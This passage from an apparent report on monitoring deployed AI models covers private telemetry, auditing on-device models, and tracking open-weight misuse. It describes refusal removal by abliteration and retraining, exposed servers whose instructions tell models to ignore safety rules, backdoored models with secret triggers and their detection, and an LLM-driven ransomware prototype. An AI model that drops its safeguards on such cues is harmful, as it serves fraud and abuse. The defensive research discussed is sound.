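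Apple and Google combined several of these defenses during the COVID-19 pandemic to help health authorities count exposure warnings, among other things. Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) describes how each participating phone added a little noise to its data and split the result into two encrypted parts. The phone sent these to a server run by Apple or Google, along with a range proof and an attestation. That server could see who had sent the message but could not read it. It checked the attestation, removed the IP address and exact upload time, and passed the parts to two other organizations. Those organizations checked the range proofs and added up the values without knowing whose they were.

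The phones used ε = 8, at which a phone sends the truth about 99.97% of the time, so the correction hardly magnifies forged messages. Almost 3,000 phones would have to send "no" every time to cancel one real failure. Most of the privacy came from adding up many people's reports. With 100,000 participants, the total had an ε of about 0.83 and a standard deviation of about 6. This approach is consistent with the advice of Cheu, Smith and Ullman, who recommend cryptographic systems over pure local noise where manipulation is a concern.

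The US version needed five organizations to run its servers. It was also hard to test because, by design, corrupted intermediate results look the same as valid ones (Geoghegan 2022, *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*). To get predictable test results, engineers had to build special versions of the phone software with the noise switched off. A programming error could therefore distort such a measurement even without an attacker, and inspecting the encrypted data would not reveal it.

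### Anonymity also protects the fakes

Knowing where reports come from would help a developer remove fake participants. Thousands of reports from one data center, for example, would look suspicious. But a relay that hides users' internet addresses also hides this pattern. Bontekoe and colleagues faced the same conflict when they combined their proofs with a shuffler, because the proofs must tie each report to a genuine source while the shuffler must make it impossible to tell which one. Their solution takes about 1.8 seconds of computing time on the phone, compared with 0.6 and 1.1 seconds for their two simpler versions.

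One compromise is to let the relay check the phones, as Apple and Google's servers did. Another is an anonymous credential, like the one WhatsApp uses for Scam Alert. A server checks each phone and gives it a limited number of tokens, perhaps one a day. The phone later attaches a token to its report. The server that receives the report can check that the token is valid and unused, but not which phone it was issued to. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest such tokens, but point out that an app without user accounts may have no obvious way to decide who should get them.

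Tokens limit how much damage a fake phone can do but make the damage hard to undo. If the developer discovers in June that 50,000 accounts are fake, it can stop giving them tokens but can't remove their reports from May, because it doesn't know which ones they sent.

Random audits could catch some fakes. When phones answer fixed test prompts, the developer can rerun a sample of the prompts on a phone of the same type and compare the answers. For private data, the developer would have to ask some users to reveal the record behind their report. If 0.17% of phones are fake, the developer must audit about 1,750 phones for a 95% chance of including at least one fake. The person running the fake phone could refuse to reveal the record, but an honest user whose record concerns a medical problem could also refuse.

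### Using fake phones to expose a real one

Fake phones can also threaten privacy. Suppose a system publishes a count only if at least 100 phones took part, and a dishonest server operator wants to know whether Anna's phone had a failure. The operator groups Anna's phone with 99 fake phones that all report "no." The group is now large enough for the system to publish the count, which reveals Anna's answer.

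Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, who describe Google's TEE system, therefore write that minimum group sizes are suitable only when participants trust the operator not to invent inputs. Differential privacy doesn't have this weakness, because its guarantee holds even if an attacker knows every answer except Anna's, so it also holds if the attacker made up the others.

Every step that uses private data needs this protection, even the choice of settings. Google's system can automatically limit how many categories each phone may contribute to, based on roughly the 83rd percentile of the number phones report. Suppose Anna's phone reports either one category or two, and two would mean it had an embarrassing failure. An attacker could add 82 fake phones that report one category and 17 that report two. Anna's phone would then rank 83rd of 100, so the exact 83rd percentile would equal her phone's number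 and reveal whether it had failed. The system prevents this by adding noise to the percentile as well.

Defenses against Sybil attacks on privacy don't keep the count accurate. If 1,000 fake phones each report a failure, the published number rises by about 1,000 at any value of the privacy parameter ε. The developer still needs attestation, tokens or some other way to limit fake reports.

### When the developer wants a good number

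Even without fake phones, a developer can publish a misleading failure rate by choosing what to measure, what counts as a failure and which results to release.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, let a small group of companies, notably Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. In experiments on the real site, submitting several versions could bring an advantage even when the models were identical. The extent of the problem is in dispute, and LMArena has published a response.

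A company can use the same trick with failure rates. Suppose it tests ten builds on 10,000 uses each, and all of them really fail 1% of the time. By chance, the best one will appear to fail only about 0.85% of the time. Publishing only that figure would mislead readers, even though the measurement is real.

A company can also change its reported failure rate by choosing a different threshold. If a judge rates each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 10, counting only answers rated 9 or higher as failures gives a much lower rate than counting those rated 6 or higher. Either threshold may be defensible, so an outsider needs to know whether the company chose it before or after seeing the results.

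A public log can settle some of these questions. In Google's system, the logged access policy limits how often the system may use each upload. If the limit is one use, the company can't ask ten versions of a question about the same uploads and publish the most flattering answer. It could still divide the uploads into ten batches and use a different version of the question for each.

But the guarantees in the log concern privacy. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues explain that they can prove differential privacy without fixing the judge's instructions or the cap on each phone's contribution, so they leave both out of the access policy. Both can change the result. Suppose 90 phones each record one wrongful refusal and another 10 record 20 each. With a cap of one per phone, the system counts only 100 of the 290 refusals. The automatic setting would probably choose the same cap, so about two-thirds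 of the refusals could go uncounted without anyone intending it.

A company could make its choices easier to check by logging the judge's instructions, the threshold, the cap and a publication date before collecting any data. Outsiders would then notice if the company changed what it was measuring or never published the results. The company would lose some flexibility, since it would have to log new instructions whenever it wanted to look for a new kind of failure.

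Even then, the company would control what enters the calculation. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't prevent the operator from adding fake inputs. A company could halve its measured failure rate by adding one fake phone with no failures for every real one. The log would record only that the approved software had added up the answers and applied the promised amount of noise.

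## What can outsiders learn by testing the shipped model?

A company can pad its own failure count with reports from fake phones, but it can't stop a phone's owner from testing the model on it and publishing the results. The developer of a hosted model can see such tests in its logs and close the tester's account. A model on a phone runs offline, and Apple doesn't charge outside developers to use its on-device language model. An auditor can therefore run tens of thousands of tests without Apple's help or knowledge.

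Auditors can also give the model two texts that differ by one word and check whether the output changes in a way it shouldn't, a comparison that no user ever sees.

### How Apple's model summarizes people

AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) used such comparisons to look for bias in summaries by Apple's model, which has roughly 3 billion parameters. The nonprofit built an app on Apple's interface for outside developers and used it to submit texts for the model to summarize.

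One set consisted of 200 invented news stories, each in four versions that differed only in the main character's stated ethnicity. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* reports that the model summarized each version ten times, producing 8,000 summaries. The summaries mentioned the character's ethnicity 53% of the time when the character was white, 64% when Black, 86% when Hispanic and 89% when Asian. Any one of these summaries could be reasonable, since a summary has to leave something out, but the gap must come from the model because the stories were otherwise identical.

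Another set had more than 70,000 scenarios, each with two people in different jobs and a pronoun that could refer to either. An example would be "The surgeon phoned the nurse because she was running late." A faithful summary keeps the ambiguity, but 77% of the summaries tied the pronoun to one person. Of those, 67% followed a gender stereotype, such as by taking "she" to mean the nurse. So about half of all summaries contained an invented detail that matched a stereotype, and another quarter contained one that went against a stereotype.

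AI Forensics also wrote 900 ambiguous scenarios about other traits, such as religion, disability and sexual orientation. One scenario described two clients, one of whom had tested positive, without identifying which one. In its summary, the model attributed the result to the gay client. The model invented associations like this 15% of the time, and 72% of the invented associations followed a stereotype.

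Google's Gemma3-1B, an open-weight model with a third as many parameters, invented associations in 6% of the same scenarios, and 59% of these were stereotypical. If each scenario produced one summary, Gemma invented associations in 54 summaries and Apple's model in 135, a gap far too large to be chance. The difference in the stereotypical share, 59% against 72%, is weaker evidence because chance could plausibly produce it in samples this small.

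The 8,000 news summaries, plus at least one for each of the 70,000 job scenarios and 900 social ones, come to about 79,000. The Decoder and AppleInsider both give the total as "more than 10,000", which is true but far too low.

A smaller test used 200 real BBC headlines. The summaries kept women's first names 80% of the time and men's 69%. This result is harder to interpret because the headlines about men and women involved different people. A model may drop a person's first name because they are famous rather than because of their gender.

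### Were the test messages too artificial?

AppleInsider says the research's biggest flaw is that real messages may not contain such ambiguous pronouns. AI Forensics concedes that its scenarios are "synthetic constructions designed to probe specific bias dimensions, not naturalistic notifications." But it can answer the related suspicion that ambiguous texts force any model to guess, since Gemma guessed much less often on the same texts.

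AppleInsider adds in the study's defense that even a small bias matters on hundreds of millions of devices. How much it matters depends on how common ambiguous messages are. Suppose phones summarize 100 million messages a day. If one message in 1,000 doesn't make clear which of two people it refers to, a 15% rate produces 15,000 invented associations daily, but if only one in 100,000 is ambiguous, it produces 150. The study doesn't show which frequency is closer to the truth.

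The objection has less force against the ethnicity test, since real news stories sometimes state a person's ethnicity. Some evidence also comes from natural text. In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), psychologists rated three small open-weight models' summaries of interviews about people's lives. They found stereotypes in the summaries, with more harmful ones about Black people and about men. The summaries of one interview consistently left out the death of the speaker's brother. The study used other models and texts much longer than a notification, so it supports the claim that small models stereotype real people but is little help in estimating how often Apple's does.

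### Finding models that users never see

AI Forensics knew which model it wanted to test, but some apps run models their users have never heard of, and an auditor first has to find them. In *A Picture is Worth 500 Labels* (2024), West and five co-authors searched for hidden models in the Android versions of TikTok and Instagram.

*A Glimpse Into the Pandora's Box*, the researchers' later account of the project, describes how they did it. They began in 2022 by decompiling the apps, or converting them back into readable code, and looking for calls to well-known AI libraries. They found none, because both companies had disguised their code. So they built a custom version of the phone's operating system that recorded everything an app did. They then used the apps as usual and searched the recordings for signs of a running model. Once they found one, they used instrumentation, which means adding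 recording and control software to a running program, to feed the model their own images and read its outputs.

TikTok's model ran whenever the camera was open and a face was in view. It estimated the person's age and gender from every frame, and the app wrote the results to an encrypted file. The researchers found no evidence that this data left the phone. They then tested the model on hundreds of thousands of labeled faces. It put the average age of babies and toddlers at 13, which is TikTok's minimum age for an account, and it was highly inaccurate about the gender of Black people.

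Instagram's model ran as soon as a user selected a picture for a Reel (a short video post), even if the user never posted it. It scored the picture for more than 500 concepts, including "beard," "crucifix" and "Great Wall of China." On a set of artificial portraits, it strongly associated Asian women with the Great Wall. When the researchers looked again after publication, they found a new model with more than 1,500 concepts.

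Users couldn't have reported these errors through a feedback button, because the apps didn't show the outputs to anyone. West, Cagiltay and colleagues (*Impressively Scary*, 2025) demonstrated the two models to 21 users, who had not known what the models computed or when they ran. Of the 17 who answered a survey at least two weeks later, eight said they had changed how they used the apps.

Instrumentation can show a model's inputs and outputs, but the consequences of those outputs may depend on code on the company's servers. The researchers could not determine what TikTok used its age estimates for. Mistaking a toddler for a 13-year-old would be serious if TikTok used the estimate to check ages, but harmless if it only used the estimate to place a face filter.

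### Did the auditors test what people actually use?

A model tested through the developer interface may behave differently from the vendor's own feature. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple's technical report, describes adapters for individual features, safety tests for each feature, and guardrails in the developer interface meant to limit harmful inputs and outputs. Like Pandey and colleagues, AI Forensics tested the general model behind those guardrails, without the adapter that Apple's own summaries use.

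The results therefore apply most directly to outside apps that summarize text through Apple's interface. The Decoder's headline overstates the evidence, since the notification feature could perform better or worse. Auditors could test this by sending some of the same messages to a phone they own and reading the summaries on its lock screen. This is slow, but 500 messages would be enough to measure a rate of around 15% to within about 3 percentage points.

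Extracting a model from the phone doesn't fully solve the problem either, because even a genuine model file may be only part of the feature. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files from Apple's system software and from devices, including models that sort text messages, predict battery charging and rank search results. On 20 sample messages, the text-message filter for Indian English separated promotions from other messages perfectly, while the one for Brazilian Portuguese got 11 right. The Brazilian filter at first failed to load on the test device because Apple delivers one of its language components separately. For the US English filter, Agyemang and colleagues never found the component that turns text into numbers and had to build a substitute.

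Agyemang and colleagues also gave the filters ten phishing messages they had written. The filters labeled eight or nine of them "transactional," the category for things like orders and reminders. The researchers stress that they measured the label, not whether the phone would have put the message in the inbox.

Test results also depend on which version of the model the auditor tested. Apple ships some models inside the operating system, downloads others on demand, and distributes some as A/B variants (alternative versions for different groups of users), so two phones with the same version of iOS can run different models. In June 2026, Apple introduced the successor to the model generation that AI Forensics had tested in its study, published four months earlier, so the 15% figure may already be out of date. Human graders preferred the new 3-billion-parameter model on 45.6% of prompts and the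 old one on 23.3%, but Apple's announcement gives no figures for stereotypes.

AI Forensics could run the same scenarios on the new model. But a vendor that knows the scenarios could train its model to pass them, so auditors should keep some tests private. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), an outside study that included tests of bias in Apple's models, used custom questions to avoid answers the company had already optimized.

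### From a test rate to a field failure rate

Even a perfect test of the right model measures failures on texts that the auditor chose. To estimate the field failure rate, the auditor has to know how often each kind of text occurs. If kind k makes up a share w_k of real uses and the model fails on a share f_k of the tests of that kind, then

estimated field failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

The numbers in this table are illustrative, although the 15% is borrowed from AI Forensics.

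| Kind of message | Share of real summaries | Failure rate in tests | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About one person | 90% | 0.2% | 0.180% |
| About several people, clear who did what | 9.5% | 1% | 0.095% |
| About several people, unclear who did what | 0.5% | 15% | 0.075% |

The total is 0.35%. An auditor who ran the same number of tests on each kind and took the plain average would report 5.4%, about 15 times the correct figure.

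The total depends as much on each message type's share of real summaries as on the test results. If unclear messages made up 2% of real summaries instead of 0.5%, and the share about one person fell by the same amount, the total would rise to about 0.57%.

Weighting also changes which tests are worth running. With 900 tests of unclear messages, the 15% failure rate is uncertain by about 2.3 percentage points, but this adds only about 0.01 points of uncertainty to the total because such messages are so rare. The 0.2% rate for messages about one person affects the total far more, and measuring it to within 0.05 points takes about 31,000 tests. Difficult texts like those AI Forensics wrote are better for finding bias, but most tests should use ordinary texts if the goal is to estimate the failure rate in the field.

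The method assumes that the test messages in each row resemble the real ones. If all the unclear test messages are about surgeons and nurses, while the real ones are mostly about relatives, the 15% may be wrong for real messages, and changing the weights won't correct it. More rows would help, but each requires additional tests and more detailed knowledge of what people do with their phones.

Only the vendor can supply that knowledge. It would have to publish:

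- a definition of each kind of task, precise enough for an outsider to sort test texts in the same way
- each kind's share of uses, separately by language and model version
- the period covered, and what proportion of users had agreed to contribute
- the amount of privacy noise and any minimum group size, so that auditors know what is missing

The private counting systems already described could produce all of this without exposing anyone's messages. Apple is well placed to go further, because it already uses participating phones to find which synthetic emails most resemble their owners' mail. If it published the emails selected most often, auditors would have realistic test texts as well as weights. Apple could tune its model on those emails before publishing them, so auditors would still need to write their own variants.

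A weighted rate also doesn't reflect how serious each failure is. A summary that attributes a positive test result to the wrong client does more damage than one that gets a pronoun wrong, so auditors should also report each kind of failure separately.

### Weights, version logs and legal protection

Access to the weights would make most of this work easier. Auditors could run tests on fast servers, repeat an old test after the vendor replaced the model, and check each other's results. But with the same access, fraudsters could practice against a scam filter until their messages got through, and anyone could retrain a language model to drop its refusals.

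Keeping weights secret offers little protection for many small models. Agyemang and colleagues found readable weights in 368 of the 1,137 files. A vendor could publish the weights of its simple classifiers and give vetted researchers access to its larger models and to the adapters and instructions that its own features use.

A public version log, like the one for Scam Alert, would help even if the weights stayed private. Each entry would need a fingerprint of the file (a short code computed from its contents), the release date and the devices that receive it. Auditors could then state exactly what they had tested, and readers could check whether their own phones still ran it. Agyemang and colleagues used such fingerprints to show that all 22 files of one type on the iPad were identical to those on the iPhone, so a defect in one would also be in the other. The weights should have their own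 fingerprint, because the researchers also found copies with identical weights but different internal build numbers.

Auditors' legal protection depends on how they reach the model. Apple's developer interface comes with acceptable-use requirements, which *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026) cites in its analysis of AI built into operating systems. An auditor measuring refusals has to ask for harmful content, and a vendor could treat that as a violation and close the auditor's developer account.

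Extracting the model can also raise legal problems. In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits people from bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. An exemption covers good-faith security research, but not research into problems such as stereotypes in summaries, which aren't security flaws. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress declined to add an exemption for research into bias and other harmful behavior in generative AI. The Copyright Office had argued that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from platforms' control over accounts, not from the ban on bypassing locks. That argument applies much better to hosted models than to an encrypted file on a researcher's own phone.

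EU law is more favorable to testing. The Software Directive allows a program's lawful user to observe, study and test how it works while running it, and contracts can't take away this right. The directive's permission to decompile is much narrower, and it is unclear whether a model's weights count as a program. AI Forensics also argues that Apple's model falls under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, but those rules mainly entitle regulators and companies that build on a model to documentation, and don't give independent auditors access.

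A workable safe harbor would protect people who test models on their own devices, including with harmful prompts, and publish the results. In return, it could require them to take the same precautions as Agyemang and colleagues, who used devices and software images they owned, collected no user data and did not redistribute Apple's weights.

Auditors also need somewhere to send their findings. The researchers who studied TikTok had earlier found that Cisco's Webex extracted audio measurements from calls while users were muted, and Cisco stopped after they reported it. Agyemang and colleagues sent Apple's security team three reports, one about a crash and two about leaks of internal information. Apple declined all three because the problems did not cross a security boundary. The researchers never reported their phishing result, and a security team applying the same test would probably have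 declined that too.

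## What can still be observed once anyone can download the weights?

The developer of an open-weight model has no software on users' devices, so it can't count failures, send out test prompts or replace a faulty version the way a phone maker can. Users also have no duty to report failures.

Users may also have changed the model. Developers sometimes publish filters that screen requests and answers, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone with the weights can trivially disable these filters. Further training can also remove the model's refusals, so a report of a harmful answer may concern a variant that the developer has never seen. People who remove the refusals on purpose won't report the harmful answers they get.

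Outside managed fleets, developers and outsiders therefore have to rely on indirect evidence.

### The same model on hosted services

Many people use open-weight models through companies that run them on servers, and these companies can observe what the original developer can't. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed records of more than 100 trillion tokens (pieces of words) from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to over 300 models. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens. Roleplay made up more than half of the use of open-weight models.

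The researchers saw no prompts or answers. OpenRouter sorts about 0.25% of prompts by topic, and only for users who agreed to this in return for a discount. The classifier reads at most the first 1,000 characters. The study's categories are subjects like programming, translation and education, so a request for a phishing email might count as ordinary business writing.

A hosting company could look for failures by having a judge model check a sample of the model's answers to users who consent. If a hosted copy often mistranslates a dosage, a local copy of the same weights probably does too. But the two may behave differently. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts offering the same open-weight model differed in how much text the model could take in, which features worked and how errors appeared. Local copies are also usually compressed, which can change how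 often a model refuses requests.

Hosted use is a less reliable guide to misuse, because someone planning a fraud has good reason to avoid a service that links each request to an account and a payment method.

Unlike a phone maker with an opt-in program, the developer of an open-weight model doesn't know how much use goes unobserved. The nearest substitute is the download count on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, which *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses as its primary measure of adoption. According to Casper and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month. Download counts don't show how much a model is used, since one download may serve a thousand employees and another may only run an automated test. When *The ATOM Report* counts modified versions, it also leaves out copies that people have only converted to formats for local use, which are the most likely to end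 up on laptops.

### Modified copies on model-sharing sites

Model-sharing sites show what people have done to a model before running it. One popular modification, abliteration, alters the weights to suppress the pattern in a model's internal calculations that accompanies refusals. This used to take expertise, but a free tool called Heretic now does it automatically. According to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the user types two lines of instructions and may wait only a few minutes.

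10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examined Hugging Face uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026. Before Heretic, people published about 89 new models a month whose safety training had been deliberately weakened or removed, and afterward they published about 338 a month. Other users then compressed and reposted these models, producing an average of 2.4 copies of each.

Published totals vary because researchers count different things.

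| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 3,471 | Original uncensored models found by 10a Labs |
| Over 6,000 | Abliterated models listed on Hugging Face in May 2026, according to WYSU |
| 8,608 | Repositories of safety-modified models studied in 2025 |
| 12,360 | All repositories that 10a Labs linked to removing safeguards, including copies, merged models and datasets |

The 8,608 repositories come from *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), which also tested 20 of the modified models. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of unsafe prompts on average, and 10a Labs cites a figure of 74.1% for the modified ones. The modification therefore works, but the test doesn't measure how many people send such prompts.

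To get closer to actual use, 10a Labs searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. It classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious. That category covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails," which need not be criminal. Only nine of the 1,643 were dedicated malware generators. A language model classified the applications, and nobody measured its error rate.

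Most of these applications probably have few users. Together they had about 11,600 stars, or roughly seven each; a star is GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, months before Heretic multiplied the supply of models. 10a Labs links this growth to Ollama, a free program that can download and start a model with a single command. The number of uploaded models is therefore a poor measure of how many people use them.

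### Scanning the internet for exposed models

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, where anyone can find it by scanning. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a 293-day search conducted with Censys, a company that maps internet-connected devices. The search found 175,108 exposed machines in 130 countries. About 23,000 of them appeared repeatedly and produced most of the observations, while 36% of the total appeared only once.

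Observers can see which models an exposed machine offers and what those models can do. Models from the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families were the most common, and 72% of all weight formats observed used 4 bits per weight. Nearly half the machines advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software. Auditors can use this information to decide which builds to test first.

At least 201 machines had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules. That is about 0.1% of the total, but SentinelLABS calls it a lower bound because it could read only the instructions that machines exposed. Reuters reports that the researchers saw potential for hacking, harassment, fraud, theft of personal data and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material. The researchers inferred these possible uses from how people had set up the machines, and the published results contain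 no count of harmful answers.

A laptop with Ollama's default setting never appears in such a scan, so the results cover installations exposed through carelessness or on purpose. The total also depends on the method. An earlier search, Censys' *Ollama Drama*, found 10,600 exposed copies, more than a quarter of them on ports other than Ollama's usual one (a port is the numbered channel on which a program listens). A scanner that checked only the usual port would have missed those. The larger total counts everything seen over 293 days, so the difference between the two numbers doesn't measure growth.

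Even the owner of an exposed machine may not know what its model is doing. Strangers can use the model to write spam or phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the machines, depending on the method, which makes it harder to find someone to warn.

### PromptLock

Malware that calls a language model leaves traces in its code. On August 26, 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment. ESET (2025) explains that PromptLock contained fixed prompts, which it sent through Ollama to gpt-oss-20b. The model wrote small programs to search the computer, copy selected files and encrypt them, and PromptLock ran those programs.

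ESET found the samples on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for security companies to examine. ESET had not seen PromptLock used in any attack and said it was probably a work in progress or a demonstration. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned two days later that the samples were a research prototype by doctoral candidate Md Raz and colleagues at New York University. ESET updated its report on September 3.

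The investigators had correctly identified the model, the prompts and the method. They could not tell from the files who had written them or whether anyone had used them against a victim. The model ran locally, so OpenAI had no logs that could have settled either question.

A real criminal might be harder to catch if a model writes new code for each attack. The NYU paper *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) warns that defenders then can't rely on recognizing known malicious code. It recommends watching for unusual access to sensitive files and controlling which programs may send requests to outside language models. Controlling requests doesn't help when the model is on the victim's own machine, but watching file access works wherever the model runs, because ransomware has to open the files it encrypts.

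### Investigators and incident databases

Some harmful outputs can be identified from their content alone. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that finds and works to remove child sexual abuse images online, can examine an illegal image without knowing who made it. Casper and colleagues cite its work, along with other research, to show that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of this kind. Developers' usage data could not have shown this, because people run these models on their own machines.

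Text is harder to trace because a phishing email looks much the same whether a person, a hosted model or a local one wrote it. Investigators therefore often depend on what people say about their methods. WYSU reports that the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, found someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. The security company Alice saw a member of a cybercrime forum recommend Heretic to someone who wanted help with scam calls. The chat room claim may be a boast, and the forum post is only advice. These cases show that people are interested in using modified models for crime, but not how many succeed.

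Incident databases collect cases like these, mostly from news reports. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry for PromptLock, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), which notes that the program had caused no actual harm and includes it because of what such a program could do. Recording it for that reason is sensible, but anyone who counts entries to measure harm has to separate demonstrations from attacks. The count also depends on news coverage. A security company's announcement attracts dozens of articles, but a family that loses its savings to a scam may never learn that a model wrote the messages.

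### Watermarks

A watermark could link a piece of text to the model that wrote it. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, with a new division at every position in the text. The software that runs the model slightly favors green words. A reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green words and calculate

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

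where T is the number of words, g the number of green ones and γ the share that would be green by chance. The score z is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance.

Suppose half of all words are green by chance. An ordinary text of 200 words then has about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of 7. A detector set to a 1% false-alarm rate flags texts with at least 117 green words. If the watermarked model writes 130 green words on average, the detector catches about 98% of its texts.

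Someone who runs the model at home can use software that doesn't favor green words. For open weights, developers therefore have to train the preference into the model itself, but further training can weaken it. If the average in the example fell from 130 to 110 green words, the detector would catch only about 18% of the texts.

In experiments, some changes to a model damaged its watermark more than others. *OpenStamp* (2026) tested several such watermarks on Llama-2-7B. Detection rates stayed high after the model was compressed to 8 or 4 bits. After training on instructions and answers, a watermark could remain strong in general text but weaken in replies to instructions, which are what most people use a chatbot for. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) studied what happens when people combine the weights of two models. Its method recovered some of the signal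 that further training had weakened, so the merged model was easier to detect than one that had only been trained further.

Casper and colleagues list compression among the common changes that can make watermarks undetectable. *OpenStamp* reaches the opposite conclusion about compression, though both cite the same 2025 study by Gloaguen and colleagues. The new measurements support *OpenStamp* for the watermarks it tested. They don't settle what happens when someone compresses, retrains and merges a model in sequence, and Casper and colleagues note that there is no standard test for such combinations.

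Even a watermark that could not be removed would identify only the model that produced a text. It wouldn't show who ran the model or whether the text was harmful, and it wouldn't help with conversations that only the user sees.

### Model fingerprints

A fingerprint identifies a model rather than the text it writes. A developer can train a model to give an unusual reply to a secret prompt, then send that prompt to a chatbot that may be running a copy. Getting the unusual reply suggests that it is. Other methods hide a faint pattern in the weights, but the developer needs the weights file to check for it.

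Researchers can also compare two models' weights without having planted an identifying mark in either. Further training changes a model's weights only partly, so a modified version still resembles the original. Statistical tests can show whether two models started from the same weights, and other methods can reconstruct which models were derived from which.

| Method | What it identifies | Does it survive further training? |
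|---|---|---|
| Watermark added by the running software | Text from that software | Not the main problem, since users can switch it off |
| Watermark trained into the weights | Text from the model or its descendants | Partly; it can weaken |
| Secret reply or hidden pattern in the weights | A copy of the model | Some versions resist removal, but not every combination of changes |
| Comparison of weights | The model's parent | Often, if it has only one parent |

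Casper and colleagues list several gaps in the last method. It can't yet handle merged models reliably or measure how much each parent contributed. It also works poorly on distilled models, which are trained on another model's answers and so share its behavior but not its weights. Someone could also deliberately disguise a model's origin. Mapping all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and perhaps thousands of new models arrive every day.

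Developers could also produce a cryptographic proof of how they trained a model, for example to show that they left out certain dangerous data. Casper and colleagues write that producing such a proof for a large model currently takes far too much computing power. They also found no mention of fingerprints or similar methods in the technical documentation for prominent open-weight models, including ten of the most downloaded language model families of 2025. The developers may have used such methods without saying so.

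The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares these techniques to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which is useful even though a careful criminal can wear gloves. The Institute expects the main obstacle to be getting model-sharing sites to adopt them. A site that checked every upload could, for instance, find unlabeled models derived from one with a known defect.

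### Does openness make failures easier to find?

Publishing the weights also helps detection, because many more people can examine the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a joint document from the Beijing-based group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, argues that outsiders can check a developer's claims, look for biases and attack the model with the same tools criminals would use.

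Access to the weights can reveal things that ordinary testing would almost certainly miss. Some models contain a backdoor, meaning that they behave normally until a secret phrase appears in the prompt and then drop their safety rules. A tester who doesn't know the phrase could try millions of prompts without finding it. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look at the weights instead. For each relevant part of the model, they subtract the original weights from the modified ones:

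ΔW = W(modified) − W(original).

The method then uses a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to break ΔW into directions ranked by size. The largest directions tend to correspond to behaviors that the extra training added. While the model runs, a monitor measures how closely the model's internal activity aligns with each direction and raises an alarm when the value leaves its normal range. Across nine setups with planted backdoors, the method caught 93% to 100% of the prompts containing the secret phrase the first time they appeared, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal prompts.

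The method was less consistent for models trained to forget a subject, recognizing between 36% and 95% of questions about the forgotten material, depending on the model. Zhong and Raghunathan also applied it to popular models and found traces of training on mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The method requires the original weights for comparison, so it works best where developers publish them.

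But inspecting a model doesn't show how people use it. A researcher can establish that a modified model gives instructions for fraud without knowing how many people have asked for them. For downloaded weights, nobody has the usage figures needed to estimate from test results how often a model fails in actual use. The backdoor monitor has the same limit, since it raises an alarm only on computers whose users chose to install it.

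Openness helps most with flaws that nobody wants, such as biases and hidden backdoors, because users have a reason to look for them and act on what they find. It helps less with misuse, because the person running the model already knows what it does.

Tse and colleagues accept this limit. They call monitoring after release "methodologically underdeveloped" for open-weight models and say that developers acknowledge the gap. They suggest studying abuse of similar hosted models, testing modified versions on public sites and sharing warnings about incidents. They expect these methods to reveal types of misuse, but not to restore the developer's ability to see what people do with the model. Their assessment is more significant because Z.AI, which publishes powerful open-weight models, was involved.

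### What the EU Code of Practice requires

In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models have to monitor them even when the weights are public. The AI Act sets the legal duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk." The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would affect only about 5 to 15 companies.

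Most models that people modify at home fall far below this threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 7 × 10²³ operations, or one-fourteenth of the threshold. In 10a Labs' collection, models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were the most common, at 41% of entries.

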